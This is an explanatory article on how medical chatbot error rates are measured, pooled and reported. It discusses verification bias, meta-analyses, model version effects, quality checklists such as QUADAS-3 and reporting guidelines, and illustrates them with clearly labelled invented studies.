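Neither Lijmer and colleagues nor Rutjes and colleagues found that partial verification had a consistent effect on the diagnostic odds ratio. That ratio can stay the same while sensitivity and specificity both change, so these findings don't necessarily contradict the chatbot example in which checking only flagged answers hid a fifth of the errors.

Suppose doctors X-ray all 170 patients who can't straighten the elbow, but only a random tenth of the 830 who can. Among those X-rayed, the test has 80 true positives, 90 false positives, 2 false negatives and 81 true negatives.

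| | Everyone X-rayed | A tenth of the negatives X-rayed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |
| Error rate among patients X-rayed | 11% | 36% |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | 36 | 36 |

When only a tenth of the negatives are checked, the share of fractures missed appears to fall from 20% to about 2%, and the overall error rate more than triples. The diagnostic odds ratio doesn't change, because the false negatives and the true negatives are both divided by ten. Rutjes and colleagues mention this possibility themselves. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation*, which also considered sensitivity and specificity separately, did find consistent evidence that partial verification affects results. It also found that biases generally affected sensitivity more than specificity.

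Poor reporting also limited what Rutjes and colleagues could examine. They had planned to study uninterpretable results and patients who dropped out, but fewer than half of the studies reported either.

### What the pooled studies of language models tested

Shan and colleagues' review contains the widest range of results, with first-diagnosis accuracy from 25% to 97.8%. Both extremes came from GPT-4. It got 97.8% of 45 general cases right in a study that used it in March 2023, and 25% of 40 cases of rare inflammatory diseases in another that August. OpenAI may have changed the model in between, but the rare-disease cases were probably also much harder, since doctors in that study were right 47.5% of the time, compared with 91.1% in the other.

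Across the 18 studies that Shan and colleagues pooled, models also tended to be more accurate where clinicians were (a correlation of about 0.54). This suggests that the difficulty of the cases, or the strictness of the scoring, explains some of the spread. The clinicians ranged from trainees to specialists, which would weaken the correlation.

The review did not test whether the source of the cases affected accuracy, but its tables allow a rough comparison. The averages below weight each study equally and leave out one study that used two sources.

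| Source of cases | Studies | Average accuracy of the best model | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published case reports | 8 | 64% | 25% to 97.8% |
| Patient records | 6 | 62% | 40% to 81% |
| Written by researchers | 3 | 57% | 53.3% to 64% |

The averages for the different case sources are close, and the best and worst results both came from published case reports. Such a broad category is therefore a poor indicator of how hard the cases are. The comparison is too small to rule out an effect of source, especially since the studies also used different models.

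Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, pooled 83 studies and found an average accuracy of 52.1%, or an error rate of 47.9%. Their analysis adjusted for medical specialty, whether the model chose from options or answered freely, whether it could have seen the cases in training, the risk of bias, and whether the study was peer-reviewed. The adjusted analysis accounted for 45.2% of the variation between studies. It did not adjust for the source of the cases or the reference standard. When a study tried several prompts, Takita and colleagues averaged the results, so they could not measure the effect of the prompt. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* points out that most of the studies had not reported their prompts in a standard way, so they could not have been compared by prompt anyway.

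Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, but found no difference in accuracy between those and the rest (p = 0.92). This is weak evidence that design doesn't matter. The main reasons for a high rating were small test sets, which don't consistently raise or lower a result, and undisclosed training data. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If half of the high-risk studies overstate accuracy by ten points and the other half understate it by ten, their average will match that of unbiased studies.

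The results for medical specialties show how unstable these comparisons can be. An earlier version of the analysis, *Diagnostic Performance Comparison between Generative AI and Physicians* (2024), pooled 54 studies and found that accuracy in nine specialties differed significantly from accuracy in general medicine. Eight of the nine had only one study each. In the later version, with 83 studies, none of those nine differences was still significant, but new significant differences appeared for urology and dermatology.

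A specialty's score can also reflect the particular diseases tested. In the later version, the only endocrinology study is the one in which GPT-4 got 25% right on rare inflammatory diseases. Shan and colleagues classify the same study as immunology. A low score for "endocrinology" would therefore not measure how well GPT-4 diagnoses diabetes.

Studies that use different scoring scales are even harder to pool. *Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making* reviewed 56 studies but could pool data from only 19, with an average accuracy rating of 76.2%. One study graded answers on a four-point scale, and another combined completeness, correctness and comprehensiveness into a score from 0 to 1. The review lists scoring differences, study design, rating bias and the choice of model as possible reasons for the variation, but doesn't separate their effects.

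### How much depends on the model

The clearest result from the pooled studies is that newer models make fewer errors on exam questions. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026) combined 207 results from 41 articles on basic medical sciences.

| OpenAI models | Pooled error rate | Odds of a right answer compared with GPT-3/3.5 |
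|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 41% | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 3.1 times |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 10% | 6.4 times |

Model version explained about 55% of the variation in accuracy (the abstract gives 56%). The type of question, who wrote it, whether it included a patient case, and how likely it was that a model could find the answer online each explained no more than 3%.

Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 increases the odds of a right result more than one of the worst flaws in diagnostic test studies, comparing severe cases with healthy controls. That flaw multiplies the diagnostic odds ratio by 4.9 on average. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the odds of a right result are the square root of the diagnostic odds ratio, so the flaw multiplies those odds by √4.9, or about 2.2.

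But the 55% applies to this set of studies, and Cheverko and colleagues had deliberately excluded much of the variation in design. They included only English questions with a single best answer, used only the first run of each model, and left out results from specially designed prompts. Every study scored the answers against a key, so the analysis could not detect an effect of free-text answers, expert panels or graders. The researchers also did not assess the quality of the studies, because the usual checklist didn't suit this kind of study.

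The share of variation that a factor explains depends on which studies a review includes. Suppose that only the model and the answer format cause error rates to vary, and that they contribute equally. Differences between models would explain 50% of the variation in a review of all the studies but 100% in a review restricted to multiple-choice questions, even though their effect on the error rate would be the same.

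Other reviews of exam questions also found that error rates depend on the model. *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* found pooled error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 19% for GPT-4, very close to the figures of Cheverko and colleagues. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* pooled 39 studies and found significant differences between models. But among the studies of ChatGPT-4 alone, chance could not account for 87% of the variation in results. That variation must come from something other than the model's name, such as the questions, the prompts or unannounced updates.

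The dental review also shows that a pooled average is a poor guide to the result of a new study. Its average error rate was 36%, with a confidence interval from 33% to 40%, but the prediction interval, which estimates where a new study's result would fall, runs from 8% to 70%.

Rankings of products are less reliable than the difference between model generations. Microsoft's Copilot had the highest pooled accuracy in the dental review (75%) but the lowest of five companies' products in the review by Cheverko and colleagues (69%). The confidence interval for the dental figure runs from 14% to 100%, so it provides almost no evidence that Copilot was the most accurate.

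### Why comparisons between studies mislead

Studies of newer models often use different tests from studies of older models. Early evaluations could rely on exam questions because models still failed many of them. As scores rose, researchers had more reason to move to free-text answers and harder cases. Someone comparing the studies can therefore confuse improvements in the models with changes in the tests.

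Suppose a newer model has an error rate ten percentage points lower than an older one in both formats, but most studies of the newer model use free text.

| | Error rate, multiple choice | Error rate, free text | Share of studies using multiple choice | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 40% | 80% | 24% |
| Newer model | 10% | 30% | 20% | 26% |

The newer model looks slightly worse on average. Something similar may have happened in Takita and colleagues' analysis. The later version added six months of studies, including some of newer models such as GPT-4o, and average accuracy fell from 56.9% to 52.1%. Harder tests are only one possible explanation, because the confidence intervals overlap and the later version also includes several small open models.

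Statistical adjustment can correct for the answer format if enough studies tested each model in each format. If every study of the older model used multiple choice and every study of the newer one used free text, adjustment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format. Adjustment also works only for features that the studies report.

Changing one feature within a study gives stronger evidence than comparing different studies, because the cases, the graders and the model can stay the same. Rao and colleagues gave 21 models the same cases, so the cases can't explain the differences between the models. With partial credit, the best and worst models were nine points apart, compared with 31 points between GPT-3.5 and the newest group in the review by Cheverko and colleagues. The gap was probably smaller in part because Rao and colleagues tested no model as old as GPT-3.5.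 For differential diagnosis, the all-or-nothing scoring rule changed the reported error rate more than the choice among these models did.

A result from a single study may not apply elsewhere. Replacing a written case with a conversation made little difference to accuracy in the study by Zuo and colleagues but lowered it sharply in the study by Mohamed and colleagues, where the simulated patients disclosed much less at the start.

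### A ranking of the design choices

The table uses odds ratios to compare examples from the earlier sections with the results for model version. Each ratio is the odds of an error-free result under the more favourable condition divided by the odds under the less favourable one.

| Design choice and source | Error rates compared | Odds ratio | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for counting an error (Fox and colleagues) | 28% and 97% | About 80 | AI reviewers applied the standards |
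| Checking only flagged cases (Korom and colleagues) | 5% and 30% | About 8 | Calculated from clinicians' errors, not observed |
| Type of case (Wang and colleagues) | 11% and 49% | About 8 | Only two diseases |
| Model version (Cheverko and colleagues) | 10% and 41% | 6.4 | Comparison between studies |
| Full record or conversation (Mohamed and colleagues) | 33% and 68% | 4.3 | Simulated patients |
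| Answer key (Ye and colleagues) | Roughly 15% and 35% | About 3 | An AI model produced most of the new key |
| Grader (Fraile Navarro and colleagues) | 25% and 46% | 2.5 | Only 24 answers |
| Answer format (Fraile Navarro and colleagues) | 18% and 19% | 1.1 | Much larger effects on some cases and models |

The definition of an error probably moves the reported rate most. Its effect is the largest, and the researchers measured it on the same material. Rao and colleagues found supporting results with different models and a different task. The choice of cases probably comes next. The table's example covers only two diseases, but other comparisons also found large differences between common and complex cases, and the diagnostic test studies found their largest average effect when researchers chose extreme patients.

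Model version ranks near the top in comparisons between GPT-3.5 and a much newer model, but it matters less among models of similar age. The source of the information may deserve a higher rank in the table, because the gap was larger when real people used the chatbots in the Oxford study. However, those participants also listed fewer conditions than the models did.

The evidence for the remaining choices is weaker. The figures for the answer key come from a benchmark with an unusually poor key, so the effect would be smaller on a typical exam. The instruction to the model and the answer format are hard to rank because their effects vary so much from model to model.

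The entry for selective checking is the most uncertain. The 5% is the rate Penda would have found among all visits if physicians had reviewed only those with a red signal for the diagnosis and counted the rest as correct. The effect could be much smaller with a better screen, or much larger if the only check were a complaint form. Researchers who have already graded every answer could easily test the effect directly by recalculating the error rate using only the answers that a screen had flagged.

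The order in the table also depends on how much the researchers varied each design choice. Switching from a common disease to a rare one is a bigger change than switching between two common diseases. When two studies conflict, a large difference in a choice near the bottom of the table could therefore matter more than a small difference in one near the top.

### Judging studies before pooling them

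Reviewers can avoid some misleading averages by assessing each result before pooling it. Many have used QUADAS-2, the checklist for diagnostic test studies that covers patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. Its questions are meant for studies that test patients, so reviewers of language models have had to adapt it.

Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, treated the test cases as the patients and assessed how well they represented real cases. For the index test, they checked whether the researchers had standardised the prompts, number of runs and grading rules and named the model's version and settings, and whether they had changed the prompt after seeing the results. For the reference standard, they judged the reliability of the answers counted as correct.

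These changes are sensible, but they mix bias with applicability. Gendler and colleagues rated studies at high risk of bias for using simplified cases that lacked the variety of real patients, which is mainly an applicability problem. The adaptations they describe also leave out flow and timing, the part of QUADAS-2 that covers patients who never received the reference standard or whom the researchers dropped from the analysis.

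QUADAS-3, which Whiting and colleagues published in February 2026, makes several changes that suit language model studies. Reviewers first state their question and describe an ideal test accuracy trial that would answer it, then compare each real study with that trial. The new version also replaces the "flow and timing" part with "analysis" and renames the "reference standard" part "target condition". According to the University of Bristol, reviewers define the question and ideal trial once per review, draw a flow diagram for each study, and judge bias and applicability for each estimate they select.

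Judging each error rate separately is useful because a language model study often reports many, and their risk of contamination can differ. Published cases may be in a later model's training data but not in an older model's. Takita and colleagues gave each study one overall rating, even when it had tested 12 models.

Suppose a review asks how well chatbots triage adults who contact a medical advice line. In the ideal trial, researchers would include every adult who wrote to the line during a set period. Patients would talk to the chatbot themselves and answer its questions. Doctors who hadn't seen the chatbot's advice would decide how urgently each patient needed care, using only what was known at the time, and the analysis would include every patient.

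In a hypothetical study, researchers take 500 consecutive first messages from patients to a medical advice line. Staff paste each message into a chatbot, which can't ask follow-up questions. Three doctors, who don't see the chatbot's answers, decide that 60 of the patients need emergency care and 440 don't. The chatbot gives no urgency level for 10 of the 60, and the researchers exclude those. They report that it under-triaged 5 of the remaining 50 (10%) and over-triaged 66 of the 440 who didn't need emergency care (15%). They then try four more prompts on the same messages and report the best under-triage rate, 2 of 50 (4%).

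| Part of QUADAS-3 | Under-triage, first prompt (10%) | Over-triage, first prompt (15%) | Under-triage, best prompt (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Index test | Low risk | Low risk | High risk: prompt chosen on the test cases |
| Target condition | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Analysis | High risk: 10 emergencies dropped | Low risk | High risk: 10 emergencies dropped |
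| Overall | High risk | Low risk | High risk |

The overall ratings follow a rule from *Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein*, an early use of the checklist in a review of a test for infections of the brain and its lining. An estimate is high risk if any of its four parts is high risk, and low risk only if all four are low. A single rating for the whole invented study would have been either too harsh on the over-triage rate or too lenient on the two under-triage rates.

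If all ten dropped emergencies counted as under-triage, the first rate would rise from 5 of 50 (10%) to 15 of 60 (25%). The reviewers could ask the researchers for those ten answers and score any advice they contained.

All three estimates also may not fully apply to the intended use, because this chatbot couldn't ask questions and the one in the ideal trial could. The over-triage rate of 15% is therefore a sound estimate of how the chatbot responds to a single message. If the reviewers pool it with rates from full conversations, they also need to report the two kinds of study separately, or readers won't know which kind of use the average describes.

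## What a report of an error rate should state

Reviewers can judge an error rate only if the researchers say how they produced it. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies but did not pool the results as planned because the patients, models and outcomes varied too much. Of the studies, 68% used synthetic or curated cases and 77% lacked blinding. In most, the researchers asked each question only once.

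Better reporting can't fix all of these problems. Researchers who ask a model each question only once can't report how much its answers vary. In other cases, researchers leave out something they know. If a paper doesn't mention blinding, its graders may still have been unaware of which model wrote each answer, but readers can't assume so.

The review also shows why a report should give counts as well as percentages. Its discussion puts the share of studies with synthetic cases at 58%, but elsewhere it gives 68%. The results list 21 studies with synthetic or curated cases and 10 with real clinical data, so 68% (21 of 31) is probably right. Without those counts, a reader could not tell which percentage to trust.

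Researchers also often omit basic facts about the model and how they tested it. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of 137 chatbot studies from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the test or the number of chat sessions. Of the 246 radiology studies that Suh and colleagues reviewed, 27.6% gave the exact model version, 35.8% the date of access and 22.8% the number of times each question was asked.

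### What each guideline covers

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what researchers have to state in a paper. STARD-AI is the one closest to diagnostic test research. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends an older checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies. STARD-AI has 40 items, and *AUDIT-AI*, a study plan that goes through them one by one, marks 14 as new and four as modified. The new items cover, for example, who labelled the data and whether the cases resemble the intended patients. STARD-AI suits studies that report sensitivity and specificity well, such as a test of a chatbot that chooses a level of urgency.

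*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is broader, covering any healthcare study that develops, tunes or evaluates a language model. Its 19 main items are divided into 50 subitems, of which 32 apply to every study and the rest depend on the design and the task. For example, researchers who test a model on written cases don't have to say whether they had a protocol, because that subitem applies only to evaluations in healthcare settings. This is unfortunate, since a protocol is the best evidence that they chose the prompt before seeing the results.

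CHART, the guideline by Huo and colleagues, has 12 items and 39 subitems. It covers studies that put questions to a chatbot and evaluate its health advice or its summaries of medical evidence. It is not designed for randomised trials or for studies that follow patients over time. Researchers who run a trial like the Oxford study of chatbot users should combine it with the usual guideline for trials.

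The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline covers early clinical use, when a few clinicians try a decision support system on real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022), six months before ChatGPT's release. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten generic ones. According to the copy in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, researchers have to describe the intended users and how the system will fit into patients' care.

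Two other checklists concentrate on how researchers run the model. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, by Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), updates MI-CLEAR-LLM, a short checklist for studies of accuracy. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, by Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), lists 44 items. Specialists in imaging and AI made up about two-thirds of the group that developed REFINE, and nobody outside the group tested the checklist before its release.

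### Where the guidelines leave gaps

The table shows whether four of these guidelines require a report to state the design choices that can change an error rate. "Yes" means an item requires the information directly. "Partly" means an item covers only some of it, or covers it in general terms. The table omits DECIDE-AI because that guideline is mainly about clinicians working with a system, where the result depends on the clinicians as well as the model.

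| Design choice | STARD-AI | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an error, and denominator | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Source and mix of cases | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Prompt and answer format | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reference standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy of the grader | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Which outputs the graders checked | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
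| Clustering and repeated runs | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Refusals and unusable answers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Model version and test date | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

STARD-AI is strongest on how cases were selected and handled. It requires researchers to state whether they used consecutive patients, a random sample or a convenience sample, and to explain how they dealt with inconclusive results. It doesn't mention prompts, although its requirement to describe the index test "in sufficient detail to allow replication" should cover them.

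CHART has almost the opposite strengths. Researchers who follow it have to publish their prompts and all the chatbot's answers, and give the full date, city and country of each test. But they can complete every item without saying how many of their cases were emergencies. A study of a triage chatbot would do best to use both.

None of the four reporting guidelines has an item on how often graders miss errors. The closest requirement is agreement between graders, which can be high even when they all miss the same wrong dose. None has an item on clustering either, though STARD-AI requires confidence intervals and the other three cover repeated runs or the consistency of answers.

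### A minimum set

Nine pieces of information would cover the main ways in which an error rate can mislead.

| What to state | Distortion it exposes |
|---|---|
| What counts as an error, with the number of errors and of opportunities for error | A rate that is low because of a large denominator or a high severity threshold |
| Where the cases came from, how the researchers chose them, and the results for each type of case | A rate that mostly reflects the share of easy or hard cases |
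| The model version, test dates, full prompt, settings and tools, who typed the messages, and how many prompts the researchers tried | A rate that applies to a different product or user, or to the luckiest of several prompts |
| Who set the right answers, what they could see, and how often they disagreed | Faulty answers, or answers that the model helped to write |
| A flow diagram from eligible cases to graded outputs | Missing refusals and unchecked errors |
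| The grader's sensitivity for each type of error, and its false alarm rate | Errors that the grader missed or imagined |
| The number of separate cases, the runs per case, how the researchers combined them, and a confidence interval that allows for clustering | False precision from repeating the same cases |
| Results for the same cases in a second answer format | Errors that come from the format |
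| The outputs and their grades | Mistakes in any of the above, because other people can recount |

The existing guidelines already require much of this. A report should include the exact prompt because even small changes in wording can affect a model's outputs. Park and colleagues cite a radiology study in which the model's outputs changed substantially when the researchers asked it to "determine" a category instead of "calculate" it.

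A report that breaks down results by case type should give the number of errors and patients in each group, so that a clinic can re-weight the results to match its own patients. For example, a clinic could use "12 errors in 40 patients over 75, and 9 in 110 younger patients", but not "accuracy was lower in older patients".

The flow diagram has to continue past the point where diagnostic researchers usually stop. It starts with the eligible cases and shows how many the researchers excluded and why. It then shows how many answers the model gave, how many were unusable, and how many a grader read. In nine of the 31 infectious disease studies, the model refused, did not answer or ran into length limits. Gorenshtein and colleagues mention that 8% of interactions got no response, a share that could be larger than the error rate.

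Thirty planted errors of each important type would be a reasonable start for measuring a grader's sensitivity, but the estimate would be imprecise. If the grader catches 24 of 30 wrong doses, its true sensitivity to them could be from about 63% to 90%. Experts also have to label a sample of the model's own answers.

How researchers combine repeated runs can change the error rate a great deal. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly on any one run, and the researchers ask each question three times. The error rate is 40% if they average the runs, about 35% if they take the majority verdict, and about 6% if they count a question as correct when at least one answer is right. MI-CLEAR-LLM requires researchers to state which method they used and why.

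The requirement to test a second answer format is the most unusual, though REFINE has a similar item on the effects of different prompts. If the main test uses free text, the second can require the model to choose from a list. A computer can score those answers, so the second test need not add much work. Similar rates would suggest that the format matters little for these cases. If the rates differ widely, the headline rate should come from the format closer to actual use, with the other rate reported beside it.

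Publishing the outputs lets other people check the grading and recalculate the error rate, as the counts for each emergency did in the ChatGPT Health study. But real messages can identify patients, and later models may learn the published cases in training. Researchers could remove identifying details, publish most of the material and withhold some cases for future tests.

### The minimum set in use

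The following report of an invented study includes all nine pieces of information.

> The study included every message about a child with a fever that parents sent to one regional advice line in March 2026. There were 620, and 20 parents declined. Three GPs read the other 600 messages without seeing the chatbot's answers. They decided by majority that 200 of the children needed to see a doctor that day, and they disagreed about 72 of the 600. On April 6, a script sent each parent's exact words to Model X (version 2026-03-15) through the developer interface, with default settings, no other instructions and no web search. It sent each message three times, each time in a new session. The main result uses the first answer, so each child counts once. The researchers registered this plan before the test and tried no other prompt. Two other doctors, who did not know the GPs' decisions, classified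 the advice in all 1,800 answers. On a separate set of answers of known type, these doctors recognised 29 of 30 that told parents to wait, 24 of 30 that told parents to wait unless the child got worse, and all 60 that advised same-day care. An error was any answer that did not advise same-day care for a child who needed it. The chatbot made an error for 34 of these 200 children (17%, 95% confidence interval 12% to 23%). The rate was 32% for babies under one (16 of 50, interval 21% to 46%) and 12% for older children (18 of 150, interval 8% to 18%). Twelve of the 34 answers told parents to wait, 12 told them to wait unless the child got worse, and 10 gave no advice on urgency. The second and third runs produced 31 and 36 errors. Of the 400 children who could wait, the chatbot sent 76 to a doctor that day (19%) and gave no advice on urgency for another 12. When it had to answer "today" or "not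 today", it made 22 errors among the 200 children (11%). A public file contains a flow diagram and all 2,400 answers with their grades, without identifying details.

The same result might more commonly appear like this:

> Researchers tested a leading AI chatbot on 578 real messages from parents of children with a fever. It wrongly advised parents to wait in only 4.2% of cases.

The short version contains no false number. It reaches 4.2% in two steps, neither of which a reader could detect.

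| Calculation | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All children who needed same-day care | 34 of 200 | 17% |
| Without the answers that gave no advice on urgency | 24 of 190 | 12.6% |
| Divided by all children with a usable answer | 24 of 578 | 4.2% |

With the longer report, readers can also work out figures that the researchers didn't calculate. In a clinic where half of the urgent cases are babies, the expected error rate is 22%. The graders recognised only 80% of the answers that told parents to wait unless the child got worse, so they probably missed about three such errors. Correcting for the graders' sensitivity to each type of error raises the rate from 17% to about 19%. A newspaper could still use only the 32% for babies in an alarming headline, but its readers could look up the 12% for older children.

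The long version is about 350 words, too many for an abstract. An abstract could say, "The chatbot failed to advise same-day care for 34 of 200 children who needed it (17%), including 16 of 50 babies," which is about as long as the misleading version.

### Whether checklists make a difference

Checklists can improve the description of a study without improving its design. *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling* (2026) followed CHART and included the completed checklist. The researchers asked five chatbots the same 42 questions and graded one answer to each question from each chatbot, 210 in total. However well they reported it, this design couldn't show how often a chatbot would have answered the same question differently.

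Gallifant and colleagues accept this limit, writing that TRIPOD-LLM doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model and is not a tool for judging quality. Still, clear reporting can keep a limited study's results from being overstated. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, which also followed CHART, states that it involved no patients or simulated consultations, and warns readers not to treat its results as permanent rankings or as evidence about patient outcomes.

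A checklist can also affect a study's design if researchers read it early enough. McKinney and colleagues recommend using reporting guidelines while planning a study. Two items in the minimum set would necessarily affect the design, because researchers can't report results for a second answer format or a grader's sensitivity without testing them.

A more serious problem is that researchers often don't follow the guidelines. Suh and colleagues compared radiology studies published before and after July 25, 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online. The share of studies reporting the model version hardly changed (26.6% before and 28.7% after), and the share reporting full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This is weak evidence that TRIPOD-LLM doesn't work, because the later studies all came out by the end of 2024 and researchers had probably finished many of them before the checklist appeared.

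Other reviews found similar gaps. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and found that many left out prompt details and few shared their code. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covered eight studies. None published its prompts in full, and only one mentioned a reporting guideline for language models.

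There is less evidence about STARD-AI because it appeared only in September 2025. But Rutjes and colleagues found that older studies of diagnostic tests often left out some of the same items, such as uninterpretable results.

Researchers studying an AI system that analyses sound left nine entries blank in their copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*. The blank entries included the intended sample size, the analysis of errors and whether they had stored the outputs. Some of this information may have been elsewhere in the paper, and some entries may not have applied, but an editor could quickly have spotted the blanks and asked about them.

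Huo and colleagues are more optimistic, and cite research showing that reporting improved after earlier guidelines came out. That seems plausible, especially where journals check compliance. A blank entry for "number of unusable answers" is also easier to notice on a list of nine items than on a list of 40 or 50.

The number of guidelines is itself a problem. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of AI guidelines in healthcare, lists at least 27 documents and notes that the length of STARD-AI could discourage researchers from using it. A study of a chatbot that diagnoses disease from radiology reports could reasonably use STARD-AI, TRIPOD-LLM, CHART, MI-CLEAR-LLM or REFINE. McKinney and colleagues mention another radiology guideline, FLAIR. The four guidelines in the table above have more than 170 items and subitems in total,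 many of which overlap.

The nine items in the minimum set would make this worse if they became another form to fill in. It would be simpler for researchers to choose one main guideline by type of study and use the minimum set to check the paragraph that contains the error rate. STARD-AI suits studies that report sensitivity or specificity, CHART suits studies of chatbots that give free-text advice, and TRIPOD-LLM suits other tasks, such as summarising records.

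Models also change faster than journals publish. Park and colleagues point out that a chatbot labelled "gpt-4o" could have been running any of three versions that OpenAI dated between May and November 2024, without showing the user which one. By the time a paper comes out, the version it tested may no longer be available.

Without the test date and model version, nobody can tell whether a newer result contradicts an older one or describes a different model. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that researchers give the company's own version label and the exact range of test dates, and keep transcripts where possible. They should also say if the company doesn't promise to keep the version stable during the study. Saved cases and grading instructions stay useful longer than the error rate, because other researchers can run the same test on the next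 model.

Reporting guidelines also need regular updates. Gallifant and colleagues planned for an expert panel to review TRIPOD-LLM every three months, and Huo and colleagues planned to review CHART every six months until the end of 2026. Because the checklists change often, researchers now have to state which version they followed.

### What journals and regulators require

Many journals now require researchers to follow a reporting guideline, according to McKinney and colleagues. CHART has unusually close links to journals. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, which presents CHART, appeared in six journals at once, including *JAMA Network Open* and *BMJ Medicine*, and the group that developed the guideline included editors from several leading medical journals. Even so, Huo and colleagues called on clinical journals to adopt CHART when they published it.

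A journal can require a completed checklist without anyone comparing it with the paper. A useful check on an error rate would be to ask a reviewer to recalculate the headline figure from the flow diagram. The paper isn't ready for publication if the reviewer can't find the numerator and denominator.

The guidelines have no legal force of their own. Gallifant and colleagues have only proposed that TRIPOD-LLM should inform how assurance labs, which test healthcare AI, help it meet regulatory standards. Journal requirements also don't apply to figures that companies publish themselves. When OpenAI announced fewer flagged errors in ChatGPT's health answers, no journal editor could require it to report the number of answers, the number of errors or the accuracy of whatever had flagged them.
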